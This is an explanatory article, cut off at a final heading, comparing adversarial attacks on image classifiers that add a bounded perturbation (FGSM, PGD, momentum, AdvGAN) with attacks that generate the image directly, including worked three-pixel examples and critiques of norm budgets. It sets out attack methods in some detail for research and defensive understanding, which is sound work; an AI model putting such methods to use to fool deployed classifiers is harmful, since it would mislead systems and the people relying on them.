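# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: adding a computed perturbation versus generating the image directly

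## What an adversarial image is, and two ways to make one

An adversarial example is an image made so that a classifier mislabels it while people still see its true class. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one of their pictures, a photograph of a dog that the classifier AlexNet labels an ostrich after a faint pattern of pixel changes is added. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) write in *Adversarial Examples* that such images matter because attackers might exploit them and because the images suggest that neural networks are fragile even when nobody is attacking.

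Szegedy's team computed the pattern in the dog picture and then added it to the photograph. The great majority of later attacks work the same way. In a smaller group of attacks, a neural network outputs the finished adversarial image without producing a separate pattern.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel (three for each pixel in a colour image), and returns one of k labels. In a neural network, the numbers pass through a chain of layers. The last layer gives each class a score, and the network returns the class with the highest score. The network's parameters determine what each layer does. Training adjusts these parameters over many labelled images to lower a loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are.

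A three-pixel image is enough to show how an attack works. Let the image be x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), where 0 is black and 1 is white. The classifier computes one score, 2a − 3b + c, from the pixel values a, b and c, and labels the image A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. This image scores 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the classifier labels it A. Suppose that people also see it as class A.

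The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes and the others stay fixed. Here the gradient is (2, −3, 1), so brightening the first pixel raises the score, brightening the second lowers it faster, and brightening the third has the weakest effect. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, but backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes it efficiently. Training changes the parameters while the images stay fixed, and an attacker does the reverse.

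The attacker lowers the score by shifting each pixel in the direction opposite to the sign of its rate. Shifting each pixel by 0.1 gives the perturbation δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) and the new image (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), which scores 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the label flips to B. The three shifts lowered the score by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and none would have flipped the label alone. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values to shift, so each shift can be far smaller.

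This recipe is the fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives it as x' = x + ε · sign(∇L), where L is the loss for the true class and ε sets the step size. Raising this loss is equivalent to lowering the true class's score. The best-known example is an image of a panda that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon with high confidence. Stronger versions take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

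### The attacker's aim, access and budget

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose beforehand. The two aims are the same when there are only two classes, but they differ greatly when there are a thousand. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and that an untargeted attack can succeed by confusing the two. An attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that do what the attacker wanted, therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the attack was targeted.

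Attacks also depend on how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attacker can send the model many images and use the outputs to estimate which changes help. Alternatively, the attacker can build the attack on a surrogate model they can inspect and rely on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool others too.

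Papers use these terms loosely. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2019) uses "black-box" for an attacker who has a pretrained model for the same kind of images as the target. Only its "cross-domain" attacker is limited to a model for a different kind of image, such as chest X-rays.

The budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, and a norm is the ruler that measures the change. The most common ruler is the maximum norm, also written ℓ∞:

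‖x' − x‖∞ = the largest of |x'₁ − x₁|, …, |x'ₙ − xₙ|

The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel value but lets the attacker alter as many pixels as they like. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ℓ0 is the number of altered pixels. Typical limits vary a good deal with the images. Naseer and colleagues allow changes of 10, 16 or 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the smallest of which is about 4% of the range from black to white. A public challenge on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, allows 30%.

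The usual reason given for a budget is that small changes escape notice. Serban and colleagues are sceptical of this, because in most applications no person is looking at the images anyway. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives a more practical reason. If x' stays very close to a photograph whose label is already known, researchers can assume that x' has the same true label and need not ask a person to judge it.

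### Three forms of output

Attacks on classifiers end in one of three expressions.

- x' = x + δ. The attack computes an array of pixel changes and adds it to a real image. This is a perturbation-based attack, whether δ comes from a gradient calculation or from a trained network.
- x' = g(x). A network takes in a real image and outputs a complete altered one.
- x' = G(z). A network takes in random noise z and outputs a complete image that never had an original.

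The last two are direct generation. The distinction depends on the steps of the attack, because the result alone may not reveal which method was used. Anyone who has both x and g(x) can subtract one from the other and call the difference a perturbation, which is how Wiyatno and colleagues define the word, but G(z) has no original image to subtract.

The three-pixel image can also illustrate a direct attack. Generative models often build images from a latent code, a compact set of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. Suppose the code is a single number z and the decoder is D(z) = (z, 1 − z, 0.5). At z = 0.6 it outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), which is x. The score of a decoded image is 2z − 3(1 − z) + 0.5 = 5z − 2.5, so the label flips when z falls below 0.5. At z = 0.48 the decoder outputs (0.48, 0.52, 0.5), and the score is −0.1, the same as before.

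| | Adding δ | Moving the code |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial image | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.48, 0.52, 0.5) |
| Score | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Largest pixel change (ℓ∞) | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Euclidean change (ℓ2) | 0.173 | 0.170 |
| Pixels altered (ℓ0) | 3 | 2 |

Under a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, the additive attack succeeds and the decoder fails, because the budget lets the decoder go no further than z = 0.5, where the score is exactly zero. Under the other two norms, the decoder's image is closer to the original. Which method makes the smaller change therefore depends on the norm, and the usual choice, the maximum norm, happens to favor the additive attack because it spreads its changes evenly over all the pixels.

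The decoder also cannot produce the first image, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), because the third pixel of its output is always 0.5. The additive attack can produce the decoder's image by adding δ = (−0.12, +0.12, 0) to x. Whether the decoder's limitation is a handicap depends on what real images look like. If every natural three-pixel image had a third value of 0.5, the decoder's output would stay within the set of natural images, while the first image would fall outside it.

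### Where researchers drew the line

*Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) covers both approaches, describing two designs for networks trained to turn an image into an adversarial one. The perturbation network computes tanh(x + G(x)), where G is the trained part of the network, which here takes an image rather than noise, and tanh squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. The adversarial autoencoder re-creates the whole image, as an ordinary autoencoder does, but is trained with an extra penalty that pushes the classifier towards the wrong label.

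The two designs are more similar than their names suggest. The perturbation network also outputs a full image, and because it squeezes the values after adding G(x) to x, the final change is not quite G(x). If G(x) were zero, a value of 0.5 would still come out as 0.46. Baluja and Fischer even describe the autoencoder as having to "add some perturbation" to x. The difference is that only the perturbation network computes G(x) as a separate array.

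*Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (Tsai, 2018) uses the term "perturbation-based" for methods that compute small changes and apply them to existing data. It contrasts them with a generative adversarial network (GAN) that outputs adversarial images directly from noise and a class label. A GAN pairs a generator, which turns noise into images, with a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The paper criticizes the older methods because their images always resemble the ones they started from.

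AdvGAN, an attack from the same period, also uses a GAN, but its generator outputs perturbations, so Tsai put it with the older methods. Classifying g(x) is harder because it has no separate δ but still starts from existing data, which Tsai objected to.

Serban and colleagues' survey classifies attacks solely by starting point, separating those that modify a real input from those that generate one from noise. By that definition g(x) is modification, like x + δ, although classifying by output would separate the two. The survey's own catalogue does not follow the definition. It lists 20 of its 22 attacks as modification, and neither of the two listed as generation starts from noise alone. One is Baluja and Fischer's networks, which take in a real image. The other encodes a real image, searches near its code and decodes the result, much like the move from z = 0.6 to z = 0.48 above. In practice,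 "generation" seems to have meant that an attack uses a generative model.

Later surveys use that meaning in their classifications. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) classifies attacks that use a trained generator as "generation-based", whether the generator outputs the adversarial image or only δ. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) likewise has one class for generative models, alongside separate classes for single-step, iterative, optimisation-based and search-based methods. Readers who see an attack called "generative" therefore have to check what the network outputs.

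Noise at the input does not settle the matter either. The generator in *NAG* (2017) turns a random vector of ten numbers into a perturbation of 224 by 224 pixels, which the attacker then adds to photographs. What goes in and what comes out are independent choices, and researchers have built all four combinations:

| Network takes in | Network computes δ | Network outputs the whole image |
|---|---|---|
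| A real image | AdvGAN; the perturbation network of Baluja and Fischer | The autoencoder of Baluja and Fischer |
| Random noise | *NAG* | The GAN of Tsai |

### "Direct" and "unrestricted"

The distinction between perturbing an image and generating one is often confused with the distinction between restricted and unrestricted adversarial examples. An unrestricted example has no norm budget, but it must look natural and keep its true class for people. Song and colleagues define perturbation-based examples as images that the classifier gets wrong and that lie within ε of a test image it classifies correctly. They define unrestricted examples as all realistic images on which the classifier and a human judge disagree, so the first set lies inside the second. Their earlier drafts called the larger set "generative adversarial examples", but the new name is better because the definition doesn't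 involve generators.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point by proposing a contest. Defenders submit models that label a picture "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. Attackers win with any picture that all the human judges see as one and the model confidently labels as the other. The rules allow additive attacks that make small pixel changes, as well as rotating a photograph or trying likely pictures until one works.

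Directly generated images need judges to decide their true class because no perturbation budget keeps them close to an original whose class is known. In the three-pixel example, z = 0.1 also gives a negative score, but the score doesn't show whether (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) is an A that the classifier gets wrong or a B that it gets right.

Direct attacks can have a strict budget, too. The generator of Naseer and colleagues outputs a whole image, and a clipping step then pulls every pixel back to within ε of the original:

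x' = clip(min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε)))

With ε = 10, a pixel that the generator changes from 120 to 150 ends up at 130, while one it changes from 120 to 125 stays at 125. The outer clip keeps values in the valid range. Naseer and colleagues contrast this method with computing a perturbation and then adding it, although their title still uses the word "perturbations". *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) uses almost the same formula, but filters the generator's output to discourage very fine detail. Baluja and Fischer's perturbation network instead adds a δ to the image, and its training penalises large changes without setting a limit on them.

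*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) defines the terms differently again. It reserves "unrestricted" for attacks that search near a given noise vector, and introduces "non-constrained" for a generator that turns any noise into an adversarial image. It states that perturbation-based examples are a subset of unrestricted ones, which are in turn a subset of non-constrained ones. This isn't true of every generator. For example, the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) lies close to x and fools the classifier, but no code makes the decoder above produce it. The claim holds only if the generator can output every image an additive attack could reach.

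Akhtar and colleagues instead merged the two distinctions. Their glossary defines an unrestricted attack as one that replaces the natural image with a generated one. They acknowledge in a footnote that this departs slightly from one earlier usage.

Recent papers define "unrestricted" differently. *VENOM* (2025) uses essentially Song's definition, and includes rotations and altered textures as well as fully synthetic images. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), unrestricted attacks subtly modify the content of original images. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), such attacks generate new inputs from scratch. Two success rates for "unrestricted" attacks may therefore describe quite different tasks, since one attack may alter an existing image while the other generates a new one.

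## The case for computing a perturbation and adding it

A norm budget removes much of that ambiguity. If two attacks start from the same photographs and neither may change a pixel value by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, their success rates can be compared directly. Supporters of additive attacks also argue that the adversarial image keeps the true label and the detail of the original photograph, and that anyone can measure the change and cap it exactly.

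A perturbed image inherits the original's label, so nobody has to label it by hand. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a classifier on its own adversarial examples. They compared this to a model that requests human labels for new images, but with the people replaced by "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, could score an attack on all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set using their existing labels.

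Their results also show why attacks have to be compared at the same budget. The attack changed the label that VGG-16, a standard image classifier, assigned to 66.9% of the photographs with a maximum-norm budget of 7, 80.8% with a budget of 10, and 88.5% with a budget of 13. If a new attack beats an old one by 20 points, the reason may be that its budget was nearly twice as large.

An exact cap also lets defenders state what they are defending against. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) first defines the set S of changes that the attacker may make, usually every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The attacker's goal is then to find the δ in S that maximises the loss L(x + δ) for an image x. Training a robust network means choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss small on average. If the network still classifies an image correctly in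 the worst case, no permitted attack on that image can succeed, which is what certified defences try to prove.

Adding a bounded perturbation preserves a photograph's strong edges. If the pixel values at an edge jump from 40 to 200, an attacker with a budget of 10 per pixel can at most raise the dark side to 50 and lower the bright side to 190, which leaves a jump of 140. The attack never has to redraw the edge, and if δ is zero, the output is the original photograph. Faint detail can still be lost, because the same budget can flatten any texture whose values differ by 20 or less.

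### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method, δ = ε · sign(∇L), uses only the sign of each rate of change because the norm limits the size of each δᵢ to ε. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by about g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with pixel value i. Each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, however small gᵢ is. The total rise is then ε · m · n, where m is the average size of the rates and n is the number of pixel values. For the three-pixel image, this gives 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6, which is how far the score fell.

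Goodfellow and colleagues used this product to explain why tiny changes have such a large effect. The combined effect grows with n even though the cap on each pixel stays the same. If a photograph has 150,000 pixel values and the average rate is 0.01, shifting every value by 0.01 moves the score by 15. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the score tend to cancel.

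In a test on MNIST digits with ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a small neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the adversarial digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For a linear classifier, the sum above is exact, so the method finds the most damaging change that the budget allows. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

In a deep network the sum is only an approximation. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss for the first 0.04 and lowers it after that. A single step of 0.1 goes past the peak and may leave the loss lower than it was at the start. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works.

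### Many steps, each clipped back into the budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the one-step method with a smaller step size α and clips the result each time:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The clip keeps every pixel value within ε of its value in the original image x, as in the attack of Naseer and colleagues. Here is the attack on the three-pixel image, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04.

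| Step | Before clipping | After clipping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.60, 0.40, 0.50) | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.44, 0.46) | (0.56, 0.44, 0.46) | 0.26 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48, 0.42) | (0.52, 0.48, 0.42) | 0.02 |
| 3 | (0.48, 0.52, 0.38) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.40) | −0.10 |

Without clipping, the third step would bring the total change in every pixel to 0.12, so the clip reduces it to 0.1. The result is the same image that one full step produced, because a linear classifier's gradient never changes. In a deep network, the gradient changes between steps, so later steps can correct earlier ones.

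Clipping guarantees that every pixel value stays within ε of the original, regardless of the number or size of the attack's steps. It doesn't guarantee that the classifier gets the image wrong or that people fail to notice the change. An attacker who starts at the original image x can avoid clipping by taking T steps of size ε/T, which add up to at most ε. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that PGD needs clipping because it usually starts from a random point within ε of x and puts no limit on the step size.

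The second clip moves each pixel into the valid range, and it can't push the perturbation over the budget. The original value is already in that range, so moving an out-of-range value to the nearest edge only brings it closer to the original. Wiyatno and colleagues describe this clip for the one-step method too.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds the worst change within the budget or gets stuck at a mediocre one. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at many different images, but their final losses were very close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment can't rule out a rare image with a much higher loss that all the runs missed, as they acknowledge.

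Extra steps in computing the perturbation matter most against a network trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, one such network labelled 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step method but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 8, so the difference is due to the search.

### Momentum, for attacks that have to transfer

Repeated steps have a cost when the attacker can't inspect the target and has to use a surrogate. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argue that the one-step method underfits the surrogate, while the repeated version overfits it by climbing to a peak in the loss that other models don't share. Their remedy is to keep a running total of past gradients and follow that:

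gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over to the next step. Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient is 0.3, 0.3 and then −0.2. With μ = 0, the method is the ordinary repeated attack, which reverses direction on that pixel at the third step. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, so the attack keeps changing the pixel in the same direction.

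Dong and colleagues keep the perturbation within budget by setting α = ε/T, while *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) writes the same attack with a clip. When Dong and colleagues used the classifier Inception v3 to compute adversarial images, the repeated attacks with and without momentum fooled that model every time, compared with 72.3% for the single-step attack. On a different model, Inception v4, the same images succeeded 28.2% of the time with the single step, 22.8% with repeated steps without momentum, and 48.8% with momentum. The momentum method won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017.

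### Networks that learn to output δ

All these attacks run a new search for every image, but a generator needs a search only during training and then produces a perturbation for each image in a single pass.

Poursaeed and colleagues considered having their network output either the whole adversarial image or only the perturbation δ. They chose δ because it "gives us better control over the perturbation magnitude". They also warned that the changes made by Baluja and Fischer's networks might be detectable because they have no fixed bound.

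To enforce the bound, they rescale what the network outputs:

δ = G(x) · min(1, ε / ‖G(x)‖)

If the raw output is within the budget, it stays as it is. Otherwise, rescaling shrinks every entry by the same factor. Clipping reduces only the entries that exceed the budget, and this difference can decide whether an attack works. Suppose a generator outputs (−0.2, +0.1, −0.05) for the three-pixel image and ε is 0.1. Rescaling halves every entry, giving (−0.1, +0.05, −0.025), which leaves a score of 0.125 and the correct label. Clipping changes only the first entry, giving (−0.1, +0.1, −0.05) and a score of −0.05, so the label flips.

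Rescaling keeps the pattern's proportions, but one large entry can shrink all the others and leave much of their budget unused. A generator trained with the rescaling in place can learn to avoid this. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained one under the maximum norm to produce a single universal perturbation for all images, it spread the change to use as much of each pixel's budget as possible.

Their image-by-image generator did best against Inception v3. With a budget of 10, it changed the model's prediction on 98.3% of photographs. This fooling ratio counts any change in prediction, even when the original was wrong, but on models this accurate it differs little from an untargeted success rate. In attacks targeting ten randomly chosen classes, the generator produced the target label 89.1% of the time on average.

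### AdvGAN

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which adds a discriminator. The sum of the photograph and the generator's perturbation, x + G(x), goes to both the discriminator D and the classifier f that the attacker wants to fool. The generator's loss has three terms, each averaged over the training images.

The realism term is

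L_GAN = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x)))

where D outputs the probability that an image is real. The discriminator tries to make this term large by scoring real images near 1 and altered ones near 0, while the generator tries to make it small by producing sums that D takes for real.

The misclassification term, for a targeted attack on class t, is

L_adv = ℓ(f(x + G(x)), t)

Here ℓ measures how far the classifier is from choosing t. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used the highest score of any other class minus the score of t, and set ℓ to zero once t had the highest score. From then on, this term no longer affects the generator's updates, so training can reduce the other two terms.

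The third term is a hinge on the size of the perturbation:

L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

The penalty is zero until the perturbation's Euclidean norm exceeds a chosen value c, and then it rises in proportion to the excess. If c is 5, a perturbation of norm 4 has a penalty of 0 and one of norm 7 has a penalty of 2.

The full loss is L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge, where α and β weight realism and small perturbation size. The hinge term only penalizes perturbations larger than c, so a generator can exceed c if doing so lowers the other terms enough. It also uses the Euclidean norm, whereas Xiao and colleagues compared attacks under maximum-norm limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10. The exact cap that supporters of additive attacks value therefore comes from the limit in the tests rather than from the loss alone.

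Including the realism term in the loss raised the attack's success rate, which is surprising because an extra requirement might be expected to lower it. On MNIST, under the limit of 0.3, the full version succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% without the realism term and 86.2% with a plain penalty on size, similar to Baluja and Fischer's. Poursaeed and colleagues had found the opposite when they added a discriminator's loss to their universal attack, so the benefit probably depends on the task and the tuning.

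The generator needs the classifier's gradients only during training, a setting Xiao and colleagues call "semi-whitebox". To attack a target they couldn't inspect, they trained a copy on its outputs and attacked the copy. When the copy was trained only on ordinary images, the attacks usually failed on the target, so the researchers alternated between updating the generator and adding the newest adversarial images, labeled by the target, to the copy's training data. This raised the success rate from 30.7% to 93.4% on one MNIST model and from 10.3% to 78.5% on a CIFAR-10 model.

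Attacks on Inception v3 succeeded on all 100 of the larger photographs tested, which were 299 by 299 pixels. Each attack had a random target class and limited the perturbation to a maximum norm of 0.01.

AdvGAN's best-known result is first place in a public contest to attack Mądry's robust MNIST network, which the abstract reports "with 92.76% accuracy". That figure is the network's accuracy under a black-box attack, not the attack's success rate, so only about 7% of the adversarial digits fooled the network. In the semi-whitebox setting, AdvGAN lowered accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for the PGD attack in the same table. But Mądry and colleagues had already lowered their MNIST network's accuracy to 89.3% by running PGD for 100 steps from 20 random starts. Most of AdvGAN's lead over PGD therefore seems to come from comparing it with a short PGD run. Attacks with the same perturbation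 budget can still differ in how hard they search, so an equal budget alone doesn't make a comparison fair.

Xiao and colleagues also tried their images on networks with defences that the attacker didn't know about. AdvGAN usually succeeded more often than the one-step method and a slower optimisation attack, but the success rates were low, between 5.6% and 18.7% on MNIST. On one of the nine defended MNIST networks, the one-step method did better than AdvGAN, at 9.0% against 6.6%.

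### Newer perturbation generators

*NODE-AdvGAN* (Xie, Wu and He, December 2024) keeps AdvGAN's discriminator and three losses but replaces the generator. The paper likens a repeated gradient attack to a numerical method for solving a differential equation, with a hand-written rule for each step. The new generator learns that rule. At each of five steps, a small network takes in the current image and the time and outputs a direction of change, which the attack follows. The attacker then clips the perturbation to the budget, adds it to x and clips the sum to the valid range.

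Every attack had a budget of 15 and was tested on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The CIFAR-10 tests measured untargeted white-box success rates. NI-FGSM is a version of the momentum attack that computes the gradient at a point one step ahead.

| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 54.27% | 56.01% | 39.86% |
| Repeated steps | 90.53% | 91.81% | 69.09% |
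| Momentum | 81.90% | 85.88% | 63.24% |
| NI-FGSM | 90.31% | 97.48% | 72.66% |
| AdvGAN | 97.06% | 86.87% | 74.67% |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 97.54% | 89.39% | 87.09% |

On ResNet34, two of the gradient attacks beat NODE-AdvGAN, one of them by 8 points, although Xie and colleagues write that their models improve significantly on all the gradient methods. NODE-AdvGAN's gain over AdvGAN ranges from half a point on VGG16 to 12 points on DenseNet121.

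In targeted attacks on DenseNet121, the gap is much wider. NODE-AdvGAN averaged 96.86% and AdvGAN 85.48%, while the best gradient attack reached only 22.06%. Xie and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks are harder to optimise and that the classifier's training on randomly cropped images disrupts the gradients. The gradient attacks also ran for only ten steps and, as far as their formulas show, without random restarts. Since they had full access to an undefended network and a generous budget, the 22% rate may reflect these settings more than the method.

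The second change was to train with a smaller budget than the one used in testing. Xie and colleagues trained a version called NODE-AdvGAN-T with a budget of 10 and tested it with 15. They reasoned that a generator with a smaller budget has to learn changes that work on many models. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of perturbations trained on VGG16 and tested on ResNet34 rose from 45.59% to 71.15%. AdvGAN reached 45.58% and the momentum attack, a method from 2017, reached 57.67%, so both generators transferred worse than the momentum attack without the smaller training budget. The improvement may be partly overstated, because Xie and colleagues chose the value of 10 based on transfer to three networks that also appear in the final tests.

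Their image-quality figures show that attacks with the same cap can change an image by different amounts. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two images are closer. On VGG16 it was 24.7 decibels for the one-step attack and 31.4 for repeated steps, although both could change each pixel value by at most 15. These ratios correspond to typical changes of almost 15 and about 7 per pixel value. The one-step attack used the full allowance nearly everywhere, while the repeated attack used about half of it and succeeded far more often.

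*NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, August 2025) changes what the generator tries to disrupt. Several earlier generators were trained to push the adversarial image's features, the numbers that the surrogate's middle layers compute, away from those of the original image. Nakka and Alahi examined one such attack, LTP, and found that it left about 83% of the 512 channels in the attacked layer of VGG-16 largely unaffected. The few channels it disturbed most all responded to circular textures, and its perturbations looked much alike across photographs.

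Nakka and Alahi therefore trained a separate generator for each channel. They trained all 512 briefly on about 3% of ImageNet's training images, kept the 40 that transferred best to a held-out model, DenseNet121, and trained those in full. They attacked 41 other networks with a budget of 10 and recorded how often the answer changed. The table gives the results for the top-ranked NAT generator, for LTP and for the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues.

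| Target networks | Poursaeed and colleagues | LTP | NAT, one attempt | NAT, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 59.2% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| 7 transformer | 16.0% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 44.9% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient | 27.2% | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% |

Over all 41 networks, one attempt with NAT succeeds about 61% of the time, compared with about 46% for LTP. The last column isn't comparable with the others because it counts an image as a success if any of ten different versions works, and the attacker has to query the target to find out which. DenseNet121 was used to choose the generators and is also one of the 41 targets, but choosing them with VGG-16 instead changed the 40-attempt results by at most about two points.

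Judged by its output, NAT is a direct attack with a strict budget, like that of Naseer and colleagues. Each of its generators produces a whole image, which a projection then brings to within 10 of the original. The additive design still differs in that the photograph itself becomes part of the output.

### What a small norm leaves open

The main objection is that a perturbation's norm doesn't reliably show whether people will notice it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which people barely see but which has a large norm because it shifts every edge. A norm also weights all pixels equally, although a change along an object's outline matters more to people than one elsewhere. People also notice many changes that are within the usual budgets. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), participants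 marked 39% of image pairs as different when the maximum norm was 8, and most of the generators above had a maximum of 10 or 15.

The original argument for a cap supported a much smaller one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. This justifies a budget of about one level, but not 8 or 10, let alone the 0.25 they used on MNIST. They defended that value separately, on the ground that the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.

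A perturbed image can keep its original label even when the perturbation is visible. A panda under visible speckle is still a panda, so a noticeable attack can still be a fair test of the classifier. The perturbation must be limited, however, because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any image into a uniform grey, which the original label no longer describes.

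*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) compares changes to a picture of a rose hip that all have the same maximum norm. One is harmless, while another changes what the picture shows. Because their norms are equal, any budget ε that includes one also includes the other. If the budget includes both, a classifier that answers "rose hip" for every image within it is wrong about the second. Shrinking the budget enough to exclude the second also excludes the harmless change.

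Defenders of the fixed budget can reply that it is a test condition, not a claim about human sight. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a similar argument. It accepts that norms are an inadequate measure of perceptual similarity but defends work on the simple case, hoping the results will later carry over to realistic cases. Xie and colleagues also say they fix the test budget to keep comparisons consistent.

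The reply is valid as a defence of comparing attacks at equal ε, because the rotation example doesn't make a comparison at a budget of 10 any less fair.

The reply is weaker at explaining what researchers have meant by the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote that they choose the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, and they left better notions of similarity to future work. Xie and colleagues call adversarial perturbations imperceptible in their abstract and then test with a budget of 15. A fixed ε supports the comparisons in their tables, but it doesn't show that the perturbations are imperceptible.

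Many measures that follow human vision more closely use neural networks to judge how similar two images look, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* notes that attackers can fool those networks too. An attacker who searches against both the classifier and the similarity measure may find an image that the measure wrongly passes as unchanged. The largest difference between the two images' pixel values, however, doesn't depend on how the attacker made the image.

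## The case for generating the adversarial image directly

An attacker outside a laboratory has no reason to keep the difference between the altered image and the original small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most research on defending against small perturbations studies attack scenarios that match no real security threat. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will put up with heavy cropping or a film of somebody's television screen, so the pirate can alter the video freely as long as people can still enjoy it.

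Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they may submit. The most restricted attacker is given an image and may make only changes that nobody can detect. A less restricted attacker, such as the pirate, may make any change that preserves the content. The remaining attackers need no original image. Depending on the rule, they may submit anything that looks like a real input, anything with the required content (such as a picture of some cat), or anything at all.

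The pirate's example is a good argument against norm budgets but a weak one for generating images from scratch, because the pirate has to start from the fight. Song and colleagues give a better example. An attacker can perturb a stop sign by putting stickers or graffiti on it, or replace it with a new sign manufactured to fool the classifier, with a different font or a smaller size. The new sign need not resemble the old one closely, as long as drivers still read it as a stop sign.

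Tsai argues that generating images directly allows more variety, because additive attacks explore only images close to existing ones. Tsai concedes that nobody has rigorously proved that this limits additive attacks, but expects images without an original to be harder to defend against. Whether they are harder depends on whether the attacker or the defender adapts last. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's current model produces a fixed distribution of images, which a defender can sample and train on. A finished generator is such a procedure, and Tsai accepts that the attacker has to retrain it whenever the defender changes the classifier.

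Most of the recent work has pursued the argument that changes made by generating the image directly can be harder to notice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* that additive perturbations tend to look like fine noise even when their maximum norm is low. A model of natural images can instead alter a texture or a shadow in ways that real photographs also vary, so people may not notice even when the pixel values change a good deal.

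### Adaptive GAN: training the generator to attack

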